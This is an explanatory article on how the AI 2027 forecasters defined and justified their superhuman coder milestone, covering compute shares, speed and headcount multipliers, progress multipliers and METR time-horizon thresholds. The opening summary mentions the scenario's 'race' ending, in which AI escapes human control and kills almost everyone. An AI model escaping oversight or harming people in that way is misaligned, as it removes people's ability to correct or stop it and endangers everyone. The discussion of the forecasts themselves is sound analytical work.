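# How AI 2027's authors defined and justified the superhuman coder milestone

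## The scenario and its definition of a superhuman coder, 2024 to April 2025

*AI 2027* is a scenario about the future of artificial intelligence that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to automate first its programming and then the rest of its research. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI escapes human control and kills almost everyone, and in the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and humans stay in charge. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented the story as their best guess. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been the single year in which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was most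 likely to arrive, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project credits the scenario's content to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen; and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo.

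Several forecasts accompany the story, on subjects such as computing power, security and the goals of future AIs. Two of them deal with the pace of events before and after the superhuman coder (SC). *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading company would have an SC. Nikola Jurkovic was then at Harvard University, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch contributed their own estimates. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts mostly set out the authors' reasoning rather than generating the plot, although the takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of the milestones.

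In the story, the SC arrives in March 2027. Two months earlier, OpenBrain's Agent-2 model is already almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering. Agent-3 adds two algorithmic breakthroughs, one that lets the model reason in a richer medium than text and one that helps it learn from high-effort solutions to hard tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Agent-3 as a fast and cheap superhuman coder. OpenBrain still keeps its human engineers to manage the teams of Agent-3 copies.

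### The concepts behind the definition

Compute is computing power. An AI company uses it to train new models, run finished ones and conduct experiments. The forecasts often measure it in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Because experiments and working AIs share the company's chips, a company that runs more AI programmers has less compute left for the experiments they code.

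Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work of improving AI software into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means thinking of experiments, prioritizing them and interpreting the results. Skill at selection is called research taste. A researcher with good taste still has to run experiments, but chooses more informative ones and draws better lessons from them. A superhuman coder automates implementation. Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly picture elite human scientists continuing to choose the experiments and handing them to large teams of AI agents.

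The timelines forecast also uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organization METR of how long a task an AI can handle, based on the time a skilled human needs for it. In early 2025, METR's figure for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded on average at 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic added the condition that the AI must finish at least as quickly and cheaply as the human. They used the time horizon as evidence of how near an SC was, but it is not part of the SC's definition.

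### The definition, clause by clause

In their summary, Lifland and Jurkovic describe a superhuman coder (SC) as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, "while being much faster and cheaper". An AGI company is one trying to build artificial general intelligence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Under the full definition, an AI system is an SC if such a company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and if each agent, on average, completes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must cover tasks in every human researcher's area of expertise. Ideation and prioritization do not count as coding tasks.

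The 5% is roughly the share of compute that the authors projected AI companies would be devoting to automated research at about the time they reached an SC. They took it from a supplement on computing power. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projects that a similar share, 6%, will run about a million superintelligent AIs at the end of 2027. The cap excludes a system that matches the best engineer but needs so much compute that running it would leave too little for the company's experiments. It concerns what a company could run, so one that chose to use 1% or 20% of its compute for AI programmers might still have an SC.

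Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in a footnote which headcount to multiply by 30 to get the required number of agents. They use the staff the company would have had under their 2025 projections if AI had automated no research jobs. Without this rule, a company could reach the milestone by firing people, with no improvement in its AI. For example, a firm with 1,500 engineers needs 45,000 agents, but if the rule used actual headcount, the firm could dismiss 1,350 engineers and need only 4,500 agents.

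According to another footnote, one "agent" may use several copies of the model at once, for instance by having them all attempt the same problem and keeping the best attempt. The number of model copies can therefore be several times larger than the required number of agents.

Speed here means how quickly the AI completes a task. An AI that generates text at 30 times the human rate but needs three attempts at every task is only ten times as fast by this measure, and an AI that types no faster than a person could qualify if it needed a thirtieth of the steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland also exclude delays that thinking can't shorten, mainly the wait for experiments to run. If a job takes the best engineer 60 hours of work plus a 20-hour training run, the SC has to do the work in two hours. The training run still takes 20 hours, so the SC meets the speed requirement even though it finishes the whole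 job in 22 hours instead of 80, which is less than four times as fast.

The standard throughout is the company's best engineer rather than a typical one. No single person is best at everything, so the clause about areas of expertise prevents a system from qualifying if, for example, it writes superb data-pipeline code but is useless at writing low-level code for chips.

The definition doesn't require an SC to be good at ideation or prioritization, but it doesn't rule this out. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the first SC to have some research taste. They allowed that it might already be a superhuman AI researcher, their next milestone, if coding turned out to be the last skill AI acquired. An SC cannot arrive later than a superhuman AI researcher, because coding is part of the researcher's job. The line between the excluded and included work is a little blurred. In the scenario itself, Kokotajlo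 and colleagues describe research engineering as "designing and implementing experiments", and designing an experiment is hard to separate from having ideas about it.

### Where the two 30s came from

The pairing of 30 copies with a 30-fold speedup appears in interviews from March 2024, a year before AI 2027 came out. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson report them in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which the research organization Forethought dates 1 March 2025. They asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee of their company had 30 AI copies, with the same abilities as the original, working 30 times as fast. They then asked how much faster AI would improve and where the bottlenecks would lie.

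Kokotajlo and Lifland cite this report and use its answers in a later step of their forecast. It is less clear whether they took the numbers from it. They call its scenario "coincidentally quite similar to ours". But Jurkovic worked on both the interviews and the timelines forecast, Leibowich and colleagues thank Lifland and Dean for feedback, and Lifland was drafting the first version of AI 2027 at about the time of the interviews. The similarity seems more likely to have come from conversations between them than from pure coincidence. In either case, the interviews are the earlier documented use of the numbers. Neither the interview report nor either forecast gives a reason for choosing 30 over, say, 10 or 100.

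The milestone differs from the thought experiment it was based on. The interviewers asked people to imagine copies of every employee, good and mediocre, doing all of the company's work. The SC does only the coding, at the level of the best engineer. The interviewers also gave the copies extra compute beyond the company's normal supply, whereas the SC has to run on 5% of the company's existing compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the change from copies of everyone to copies of the best in a footnote, but the footnote is about researchers, so it fits the superhuman AI researcher better than the SC. They also slightly misdescribe the interviews there, saying they were about one copy of each researcher.

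One interviewee thought it highly unlikely that AIs would resemble humans in everything except speed, and that they would probably be much better than people at some things and worse at others. The same difficulty applies to the SC, because its definition is based on a sped-up engineer but does not specify how to weigh an AI's strengths against its weaknesses.

### OpenBrain's fleet as a worked example

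In the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, a workforce that Kokotajlo and colleagues equate with 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same two figures to describe the superhuman AI researcher. They note that 50,000 is about 30 times the number of researchers they expected OpenBrain to have in 2027, which implies a staff of about 1,700. The fleet therefore closely matches the number of agents the definition requires.

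The figures in one of the scenario's footnotes don't match the definition. There, each superhuman coder consists of roughly eight Agent-3 copies on average, so 200,000 copies make 25,000 coders. For a staff of 1,700, that is about 15 agents per person, half of what the definition requires. The figures agree only if each eight-copy coder does the work of two. In the same footnote, the fleet uses 6% of OpenBrain's compute, slightly over the 5% in the definition, while Kokotajlo and Lifland get 200,000 copies out of 5%. These discrepancies don't affect the plot, but the count of agents depends heavily on the number of copies per agent, which nobody could know in advance.

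### 900 times the work, or 27,000

If agents outnumber the human staff 30 to 1 and each finishes tasks 30 times as fast, they complete 30 × 30 = 900 times as many tasks in a week as the staff would if they were all as good as the best of them. For OpenBrain, that equals the weekly output of 1.5 million top engineers. Leibowich and colleagues did the same multiplication for their interviews and called the result a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor.

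In December 2025 Lifland put a different number on the same pair of 30s. He was correcting his April estimate of how long it would take to get from an AI that codes as well as the best humans, at human cost and speed, to a full SC. The jump, he now wrote, was equivalent to a 27,000-fold increase in parallel labor. Parallel labor is labor one gets by adding workers who work side by side. The calculation rests on the idea that speed is worth more than numbers. Thirty engineers cannot finish in one day what one engineer does in thirty, if each step depends on the step before, and they also have to divide up the work and review each other's code. One engineer who works 30 times as fast has neither problem. Lifland therefore assumed that a speedup of *s* is worth *s*² extra workers:

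parallel labor = copies × speed² = 30 × 30² = 27,000.

The agents still complete 900 times as many tasks. The larger figure is an estimate of how many engineers at ordinary speed a company would need to be equally well off. It depends heavily on the exponent, which Lifland assumed rather than derived. An exponent of 1 gives 900, and an exponent of 1.5 gives about 4,900.

He needed the conversion because progress comes in different mixes of speed and copies. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, the amount of text a model had to generate for a given result had fallen about tenfold in four months. A model that needs a tenth of the text finishes ten times sooner but uses just as much computing power while it runs, so the company gains speed but no extra copies. Because the conversion squares speed, this counts as a 100-fold gain every four months, and at that rate a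 27,000-fold gain takes about 0.7 years. Data from the research group Epoch AI showed a different mix, with the price of generated text falling 30-fold over nine months while generation speed doubled. Each copy then generated twice as much text per second, so the same budget paid for 15 times as many copies, and 15 × 2² is a 60-fold gain. On that trend, getting from human parity to an SC takes about 1.9 years. Lifland's April median for this step had been 6.9 months.

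The choice of exponent affects these dates less than it affects the headline figure, because it changes both the target and the measured pace of progress. With an exponent of 1, the same two trends give about 1.0 and 1.5 years.

### Which differences in wording matter

In his correction, Lifland attributed his mistake to reasoning about speed and cost instead of speed and copies. The mistake goes back to the summary's phrase "faster and cheaper". Elsewhere in the April forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic write that an SC must do tasks 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best humans, but the definition contains no price. A system could be well over 30 times cheaper than humans and still fall far short of the definition. For example, if a company spends ten times as much on compute as on its engineers' pay, 5% of its compute budget equals half its engineering payroll. If AI labor were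 exactly 30 times cheaper per task than human labor, that money would buy 15 times the work of the human staff, while the definition requires 900 times.

The summary's "any coding tasks" and the definition's "on average" also set different requirements. Taken literally, "any" disqualifies a system if the best engineer still beats it on even one kind of task. An average is more forgiving, but it needs a rule for averaging. Suppose an AI does nine out of ten equally long tasks 60 times as fast as the best engineer, and the tenth at the engineer's own pace. The average of its ten speeds is about 54, which passes. Measured by the total time for all ten tasks, it is less than nine times as fast, which fails. An AI with uneven skills, the kind people expected, could meet the "average" requirement years before the "any" requirement.

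Other passages favor a lenient reading of "any". Kokotajlo and Lifland concede in a footnote that such AIs might not be faster and cheaper at every task. In an appendix to the timelines forecast, the SC has to do as good a job overall as all the company's human programmers combined, so it can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another.

To set the 30-fold headcount, Lifland and Jurkovic multiply the number of "human research engineers" in the timelines forecast, while Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the number of "human researchers" in the takeoff forecast. If the 1,700 people at OpenBrain included 1,000 engineers, the threshold would be 30,000 agents under the first wording and 51,000 under the second. At the rates of improvement in Lifland's correction, that difference amounts to a few months at most. The takeoff forecast also uses "top coder" instead of "best engineer", which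 changes nothing. Its breadth requirement has a softer variant, in which the system must on average do as well for other top coders with complementary skills. A system with a gap in one obscure specialty might therefore meet this definition but not the one in the timelines forecast.

The authors' guesses about the first SC's research taste vary more than any of this. In the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that it will be at or above the 50th percentile of researchers at the leading companies. A footnote there, written in the first person singular, puts it at roughly the 80th percentile, with a 20% chance that it equals or exceeds the best AI researcher. The takeoff forecast puts it at the 25th percentile. In the story, Agent-2 is also at the 25th percentile two months before the SC, but relative to OpenBrain's own scientists. Part of the spread may come from differences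 between the authors, since Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the takeoff forecast is closer to Kokotajlo's views than to Lifland's. The definition requires no research taste, so an AI at any of these levels would count as an SC, but its level would affect how much it sped up research.

### Lifland's choice between two workforces

In August 2026 Lifland gave AXRP a version of the definition that does not use task averages. An AI is a superhuman coder if the company would be indifferent between having it and having a workforce of 30 copies of each of its human coders, with every copy sped up 30 times. The humans in the comparison do not use AI, leaving aside the disruption of removing it from their daily work. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, at first thought the 30-fold boosts went to the AI, so that a sped-up AI only had to equal an ordinary staff. Lifland explained that they go to the humans.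 He used the comparison to explain the Automated Coder, a weaker milestone that he and his colleagues had since adopted, for which the human workforce gets no boost.

The restatement addresses the interviewee's worry about uneven skills, at least in principle, because the company judges the AI as a whole and can let its strengths make up for its weaknesses. It also differs from the April 2025 test. The humans are copies of the actual staff, so the standard drops from the best engineer to the existing mixture, and Lifland did not mention the 5% of compute. The AI also doesn't have to be 30 times as fast. Agents at only ten times human speed fail the original definition regardless of their number, but they could pass the restatement if the company had enough of them. How many it would need depends on how much speed matters relative to numbers. It would need 90 agents per engineer if only the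 number of completed tasks matters, or 270 if Lifland's squared exponent is right.

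## Why coding was the first milestone, April 2025

In a 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland said AI 2027 focused on coding because of its role in AI research. Once AIs do the research, they can build better AIs, which then do the research faster. The authors wanted to know when this loop would start, because it could lead to superintelligence very quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the loop to improve AIs mainly through software, meaning algorithms and data. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but producing a better chip at scale takes a long time.

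AI 2027 predicted that AI would take over implementing experiments before deciding which ones to run, because it is easier to train an AI to code than to make those decisions. Human programmers have written a great deal of code for it to learn from. Developers can also generate new practice problems, since a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. There is no such test for whether research contributes much to its field. Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that AI systems in early 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments.

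Kokotajlo and Lifland also argued that AI companies have a commercial incentive to automate their own research before other people's jobs, that they have easy access to the necessary data, and that the work is mostly cognitive. These points apply to AI research in general, but coding was the part that AI was already doing.

The last reason was practical. Lifland told AXRP that in 2024, AI seemed likely to reach the top score by about 2027 on every benchmark Kokotajlo could find. METR's time horizon, which comes largely from software tasks, then gave the team a trend they could extend to the automation of coding, and from there they could reason about what would follow. But METR published the trend in March 2025, when the team had been drafting for about a year, so it explains their forecasting method better than the story's plot.

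### Four milestones and the progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland divided takeoff into four milestones. They estimated a progress multiplier for each milestone and how long humans would need to get from each one to the next without AI help or extra training compute.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the "race" ending | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
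|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

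The progress multiplier measures how much AI speeds up a company's algorithmic progress. If the company needs five weeks without AI help to improve its algorithms as much as it does in one week with AI, the multiplier is 5. Compute stays almost constant in both cases, so the multiplier leaves out the contribution of additional chips. The humans working without AI help may still run experiments on AI models, but they can't use AI to plan or code those experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed about half of AI progress to growing compute, so if compute keeps growing at its usual pace, a multiplier of 5 makes overall AI progress about three times as fast.

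With a multiplier of 5, algorithms may still improve less than five times as fast as they did a year earlier, because the easiest discoveries may be gone by then. Lifland told AXRP that the original timelines forecast had failed to account for this. He thought the takeoff forecast had avoided the mistake, because it compares humans and AIs that start with the same problems left to solve.

The multipliers above 5 depend increasingly on research taste. For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland made two estimates from surveys of researchers, 26 and 24, and settled on 25. The step from SAR to SIAR is defined as twice as large, in doublings of skill, as the step from a company's median researcher to its best. In their own survey, the difference in taste between the median and the best was a factor of 3.25. Applying that factor twice gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The last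 increase, to 2,000, is a rough extrapolation of the same kind.

### From 100 times faster coding to a multiplier of 5

An SC brings 30-fold gains in both speed and numbers, and it replaces engineers who are mostly less skilled than the best one. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore supposed that the coding part of a project would go about 100 times faster. The project as a whole would speed up far less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

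Most of the remaining gain comes from using the company's chips better. Suppose a company gives its most important team 20% of its compute. In 2025, giving that team all the compute might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle or do minor work while the team wrote code. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended, so all the compute could make the team nearly five times as fast. The company could then move its chips from one urgent project to another. Kokotajlo and Lifland called this flexible prioritization and listed four other effects.

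| Effect of having an SC | Estimated factor | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization of compute | 1.5–3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste, through bug checks and stopping failed runs early | 1.2–2 | 1.55 |
| More elaborate experiments that test more variables at once | 1.1–1.5 | 1.28 |
| Shared blind spots, because the agents are copies of each other | 0.8–1 | 0.89 |

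The geometric midpoint is the square root of the two ends multiplied together, a natural middle value for factors that multiply. The five midpoints give:

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation also produced 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. The 100-fold speedup in coding is the reason for expecting the five effects, but it doesn't appear in this calculation because the authors estimated the sizes of the effects directly.

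They then considered raising the multiplier, because an SC would probably help a little with choosing experiments and could build better training exercises for new models. But there might be bottlenecks they hadn't thought of, and the same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the SAR, which they found too high to believe. They chose 5 and wrote that it was "just a guess".

The result of 417 is a good reason to suspect that 5 is also too high, because multiplying separate estimates seems to inflate the total. The interviews Forethought published show the same pattern. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the interviewees' direct answers about the overall speedup averaged around 5, but their answers about individual effects multiplied to 14. For the SAR, the authors could instead use surveys about the whole speedup, but they had no comparable survey about an SC.

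In the timelines forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used different figures for the research multiplier. Jurkovic's median was 5.5, with an 80% interval from 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with an interval from 2.5 to 40. The intervals matter more than the difference between the medians, since an AI that doubles the pace of research would lead to a very different takeoff from one that multiplies it by 40. Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that research would speed up gradually as AI approached the SC level, so a higher multiplier made the SC's predicted arrival earlier.

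### From SC to SAR

To estimate the next gap, from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), Kokotajlo and Lifland asked how long OpenBrain's staff would take to develop an SAR if they had an SC but couldn't use it for research. They estimated a 15% chance that the first SC would already be an SAR. Their reasons were that people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate, and that a great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge, which an AI could already have.

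They thought it more likely, at 55%, that the SC would lack some skills because its training had never taught them. The staff would have to build new training exercises, such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs. This might take humans about two years if the exercises needed no more compute than the SC's own training, or about five if they needed much more, because the staff would first have to find more efficient algorithms.

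In the remaining 30% of cases, the gap would be a scientific problem. Researchers might need, for instance, AI that learns from far fewer examples, or a way to train it on tasks where nobody can check the answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed five years for this too, reasoning from game-playing AI, where researchers had overcome many similar barriers in about a decade. Combining the cases, they estimated a 15% chance of no gap and otherwise a median of four years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

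In the simulation, AI speeds up the work by a multiplier that rises exponentially from 5 at the superhuman coder to 25 at the superhuman AI researcher. Four years of human work would take 0.8 years at a constant multiplier of 5, but take about 0.4 years with the rising one. Including the 15% chance of no gap between the two milestones lowers the median to about 0.3 years. The professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a median of 0.55 years and an upper estimate of 2.1 years.

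This all assumes an SC in March 2027. If the SC arrived that early, the authors argued, most obstacles that could delay an SAR in 2027 could not have been serious, because they would have delayed the SC too. Lifland similarly told AXRP that the sooner AI automates coding, the less compute and algorithmic progress the remaining steps are likely to need. A later SC would therefore suggest a longer gap. Nobody has watched a company try to turn an SC into an SAR using only human labor, and Lifland thought the human-only times were the weakest part of the method because it is hard even to know what to ask people about them.

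### Amdahl's law and the breadth of "coder"

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *f* of the job becomes almost instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes about 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. If coding takes half of researchers' time, even infinitely fast coding only doubles their output. To make them five times as productive, AI would have to do at least 80% of their work almost instantly.

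METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies this rule to research labor, assuming that AI never automates quite all of it. Elsewhere, METR (2026) used a formula in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Output is then multiplied by *M*^β, where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spend on coding. With 100 times as much code and a share of one half, output grows tenfold. The same speedup in coding therefore multiplies output by 2 or by 10, depending on how well code can substitute for other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 5 is between these two values.

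Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the objection from Amdahl's law rested on a mistake. They imagined an AI that codes worse than humans but is superb at choosing experiments. Even if coding took up half of researchers' time and got no faster, much better experiments could more than double the pace of progress. This reply is good for the later milestones but weak for the SC, which is defined by its coding and need not have any research taste. For the SC, the reply depends on the five effects above, in which fast coding changes which experiments people run and how much compute they waste.

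The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, which snewman posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, argued that AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and that some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. If AI can't help with activities that make up just 1% of the work, it can't speed up the whole by more than 100 times. The essay called speedups as high as 2,000 times "pricing to perfection".

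Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that the definitions already rule out most of these bottlenecks, because an SAR does the whole job of the best human researchers, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck. He granted that uneven abilities could reduce the SC's multiplier but doubted this would change the overall forecast much. He suspected the authors' multipliers were too high and their human-only times somewhat too long, so on balance he expected a slower takeoff than they did.

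Snewman accepted that the objection had rested largely on a misreading of the milestones, but complained that they were easy to misread. Snewman had been unsure how broad a set of skills "superhuman coder" implied, and asked for a list of the activities it covered. Lifland replied that the milestones were meant to cover everything that researchers and engineers at AGI companies do to make AI better at AI research, probably excluding data collection. He hadn't put much effort into defining the exact boundary and thought it mattered less than snewman did.

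The complaint is fair, and it matters for the SC. Greenblatt first wrote that an SC has to beat all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, then conceded that this might be too strong. An SC that only had to do typical programming would be easier to build and could arrive sooner than one that had to do every such task, but it would leave more bottlenecks. The forecast is consistent only if the arrival date and the multiplier of 5 refer to the same set of tasks. Snewman still objected that 1.5 to 10 years of human work seemed too little to get from an SC to an SAR if an SAR has to be that broad.

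### Would AI automate other jobs first?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett questioned the order of events in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that a researcher's job requires much more than reasoning, including pursuing goals independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of a long project. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too, so full automation of AI research might come no earlier than automation of ordinary labor, and perhaps later.

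Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that AI research takes broad abilities, but still expected companies to automate it early because of the incentives, the data and the fact that the work is cognitive. They added that coding had so far been one of the jobs most exposed to automation. This supports putting the superhuman coder first, but it is weaker evidence about the superhuman AI researcher, which needs the judgment that Erdil and Barnett had in mind.

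Lifland was also closer to the critics than this exchange suggests. In the comments on snewman's essay, he doubted that coding would be automated long before "other fuzzier skills". A computer can easily check a coding task that takes a few hours, but a project that takes months has few intermediate results that anyone can check, and its goals are often vague. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the example that an SC has to write clean, secure code that does what the scientist in charge intended, which is hard to grade. That code is easy to check is therefore a good reason to expect AI to automate short coding tasks first, but a weaker reason to expect the same of the long ones that an SC must also handle. If Lifland is right, an SC would already be a fairly general AI, and the SAR might follow soon after for that reason alone.

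### Compute and the limits of coding

Some critics think compute drives most AI progress, because bigger training runs matter more than better algorithms and researchers discover better algorithms mainly by running more experiments. If they are right, adding millions of programmers without more chips would achieve little.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted much of this and tried to estimate its effect. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers said that with a tenth of their compute they would work at about 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and extended it to a thirtieth of the compute, which gave 22%. (Their formula actually gives 26%.) People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own work, so by this estimate speeding up everyone at the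 company 30 times would speed up progress only about seven times.

They still thought that better researchers could do much more with the same chips. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast. The authors also pointed to the very high pay of top researchers and to the steady improvement of models at a fixed compute cost. The survey sample was small and unrepresentative, and nearly two-thirds of the reported difference, in multiplicative terms, came from research taste. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that a superhuman AI researcher could overcome a shortage of compute than that a superhuman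 coder could, because a superhuman coder isn't guaranteed to have research taste.

The dispute also concerns how quickly returns to research diminish, which forecasters describe with a number, *r*. Each time the total amount of research doubles, the value of the AIs' own research labor doubles *r* times. If *r* is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Erdil and Barnett expected *r* to be near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median case implied about 4. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought interviews, had estimated 2 in 2022 and later reduced this to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Davidson gave too little weight to new abilities that older algorithms could hardly reach with any amount of compute. They admitted that such gains are hard to measure, so their high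 value of *r* rests mostly on intuition.

By 2026, Lifland had a newer model that treats coding and research taste separately. He told AXRP that unlimited coding labor, with taste and experiment compute held at current levels, would make software progress roughly 15 times as fast. That is three times the multiplier he and Kokotajlo had given the superhuman coder, but it is an upper limit, since a company that can code anything instantly still has to choose its experiments and wait for them to run. Lifland expected a very fast takeoff to come mostly from better taste, which multiplies the value of compute, so that an AI with five times the taste gets five times as much out of the same experiments.

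## How the milestone was to be recognized, April and May 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic defined the superhuman coder (SC) and supplied two sets of indicators that the milestone is getting close. They did not supply a resolution rule for settling bets on whether an SC exists. Such a rule would state in advance what evidence counts, who judges it and by what date.

Outsiders would find the definition hard to apply because it depends on facts they can't see. They would have to know the company's compute budget, how many human research engineers it has, and how fast its best engineer works. They would also need access to the AI, since the forecast is for when the leading company has an SC internally. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that internal models would be about 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months.

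The company itself could compare its AI with its best engineer on the same work, but the forecast doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many. Instead, Lifland and Jurkovic divided the path to an SC into intermediate milestones with a test for each. In a footnote, they described these milestones as measurable but conceded, "Benchmarks that could actually resolve these predictions don't yet exist". They expected AI to have topped out every relevant existing benchmark by then, and thought it plausible that someone would create new ones.

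### How long a time horizon would an SC need?

The simpler indicator is the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, which was 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with an interval from 16 hours to 2 years. The months and years are working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000.

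Lifland first estimated the horizon needed on real work at an AI company, with tasks measured by how long the best humans take. He thought six months would be enough, because an AI that could fairly consistently finish six-month tasks should be able to automate large coding projects. He then raised the figure to 10 years to allow for two weaknesses in METR's measurements. First, METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, and he thought the most important of these was probably poor feedback. Second, the people METR timed were competent but not the best, weren't always experts, and often didn't know the code they were working on. On issues from METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. Timing slower people makes an AI's measured horizon longer than it would be if a company's top engineers were timed.

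Jurkovic made no such correction and pointed out that the people METR timed would have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes if METR scored them the way it scores AIs. An AI might therefore beat humans at many coding tasks once its horizon reached 90 minutes. Jurkovic thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little input from colleagues, and treated 10 years as a sensible upper bound. This standard seems lower than the definition's, since an AI that automates large parts of the work with some help is not yet an SC.

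The required success rate was also a judgment call. Lifland thought human teams would score somewhat below 50% by this measure, partly because METR calculates task lengths only from the people who succeeded. The AIs of early 2025 had more uneven skills than people, so he thought they might need more than 90%. He expected the first SC to be more well-rounded, so he settled on 80%, which also let him use METR's published figures.

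To turn a threshold into a date, the authors estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Ten work-years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes, and it takes about 16.3 doublings to grow 80,000-fold. At a constant pace that takes 16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^16.3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 37 months.

| Required time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
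|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (Lifland's lower bound) | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years (Lifland's upper bound) | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

Counting from March 2025, Lifland's median threshold would be reached in April 2031 at a constant pace or April 2028 with accelerating doublings. Jurkovic's would be reached in late 2028 or August 2027, respectively. These dates leave out any speedup of research by AI, about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and the 1.2-month lead of internal models. Lifland's full simulation had a median of August 2027, earlier than both of his dates above, largely because it included an assumed speedup of research by AI.

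Lifland gave a 45% chance to accelerating doublings, 45% to a constant pace and 10% to a slowdown. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. Lifland told AXRP that the doublings might accelerate because an AI that can do a 100-year task already has most of the planning and error-correcting skills it needs for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many different skills.

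If doublings accelerate, the choice of threshold hardly affects the forecast. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months, and moving the threshold from 1 month to 1,200 years delays the SC by just 13 months. Filan, the AXRP interviewer, made a similar point, and Lifland agreed, though he added that it depends on how strongly the trend accelerates. Acceleration doesn't make an SC easier to recognize, however, because the horizon would pass through that whole range in about a year, and nobody can time a person on a task that takes centuries. If the pace is constant, there is more time to observe progress, but the threshold matters a great deal. An AI with a horizon of one year would be well past Jurkovic's median and far short of Lifland's. Lifland told AXRP that one of the method's two biggest limitations was that "people disagree wildly on the level of capability needed".

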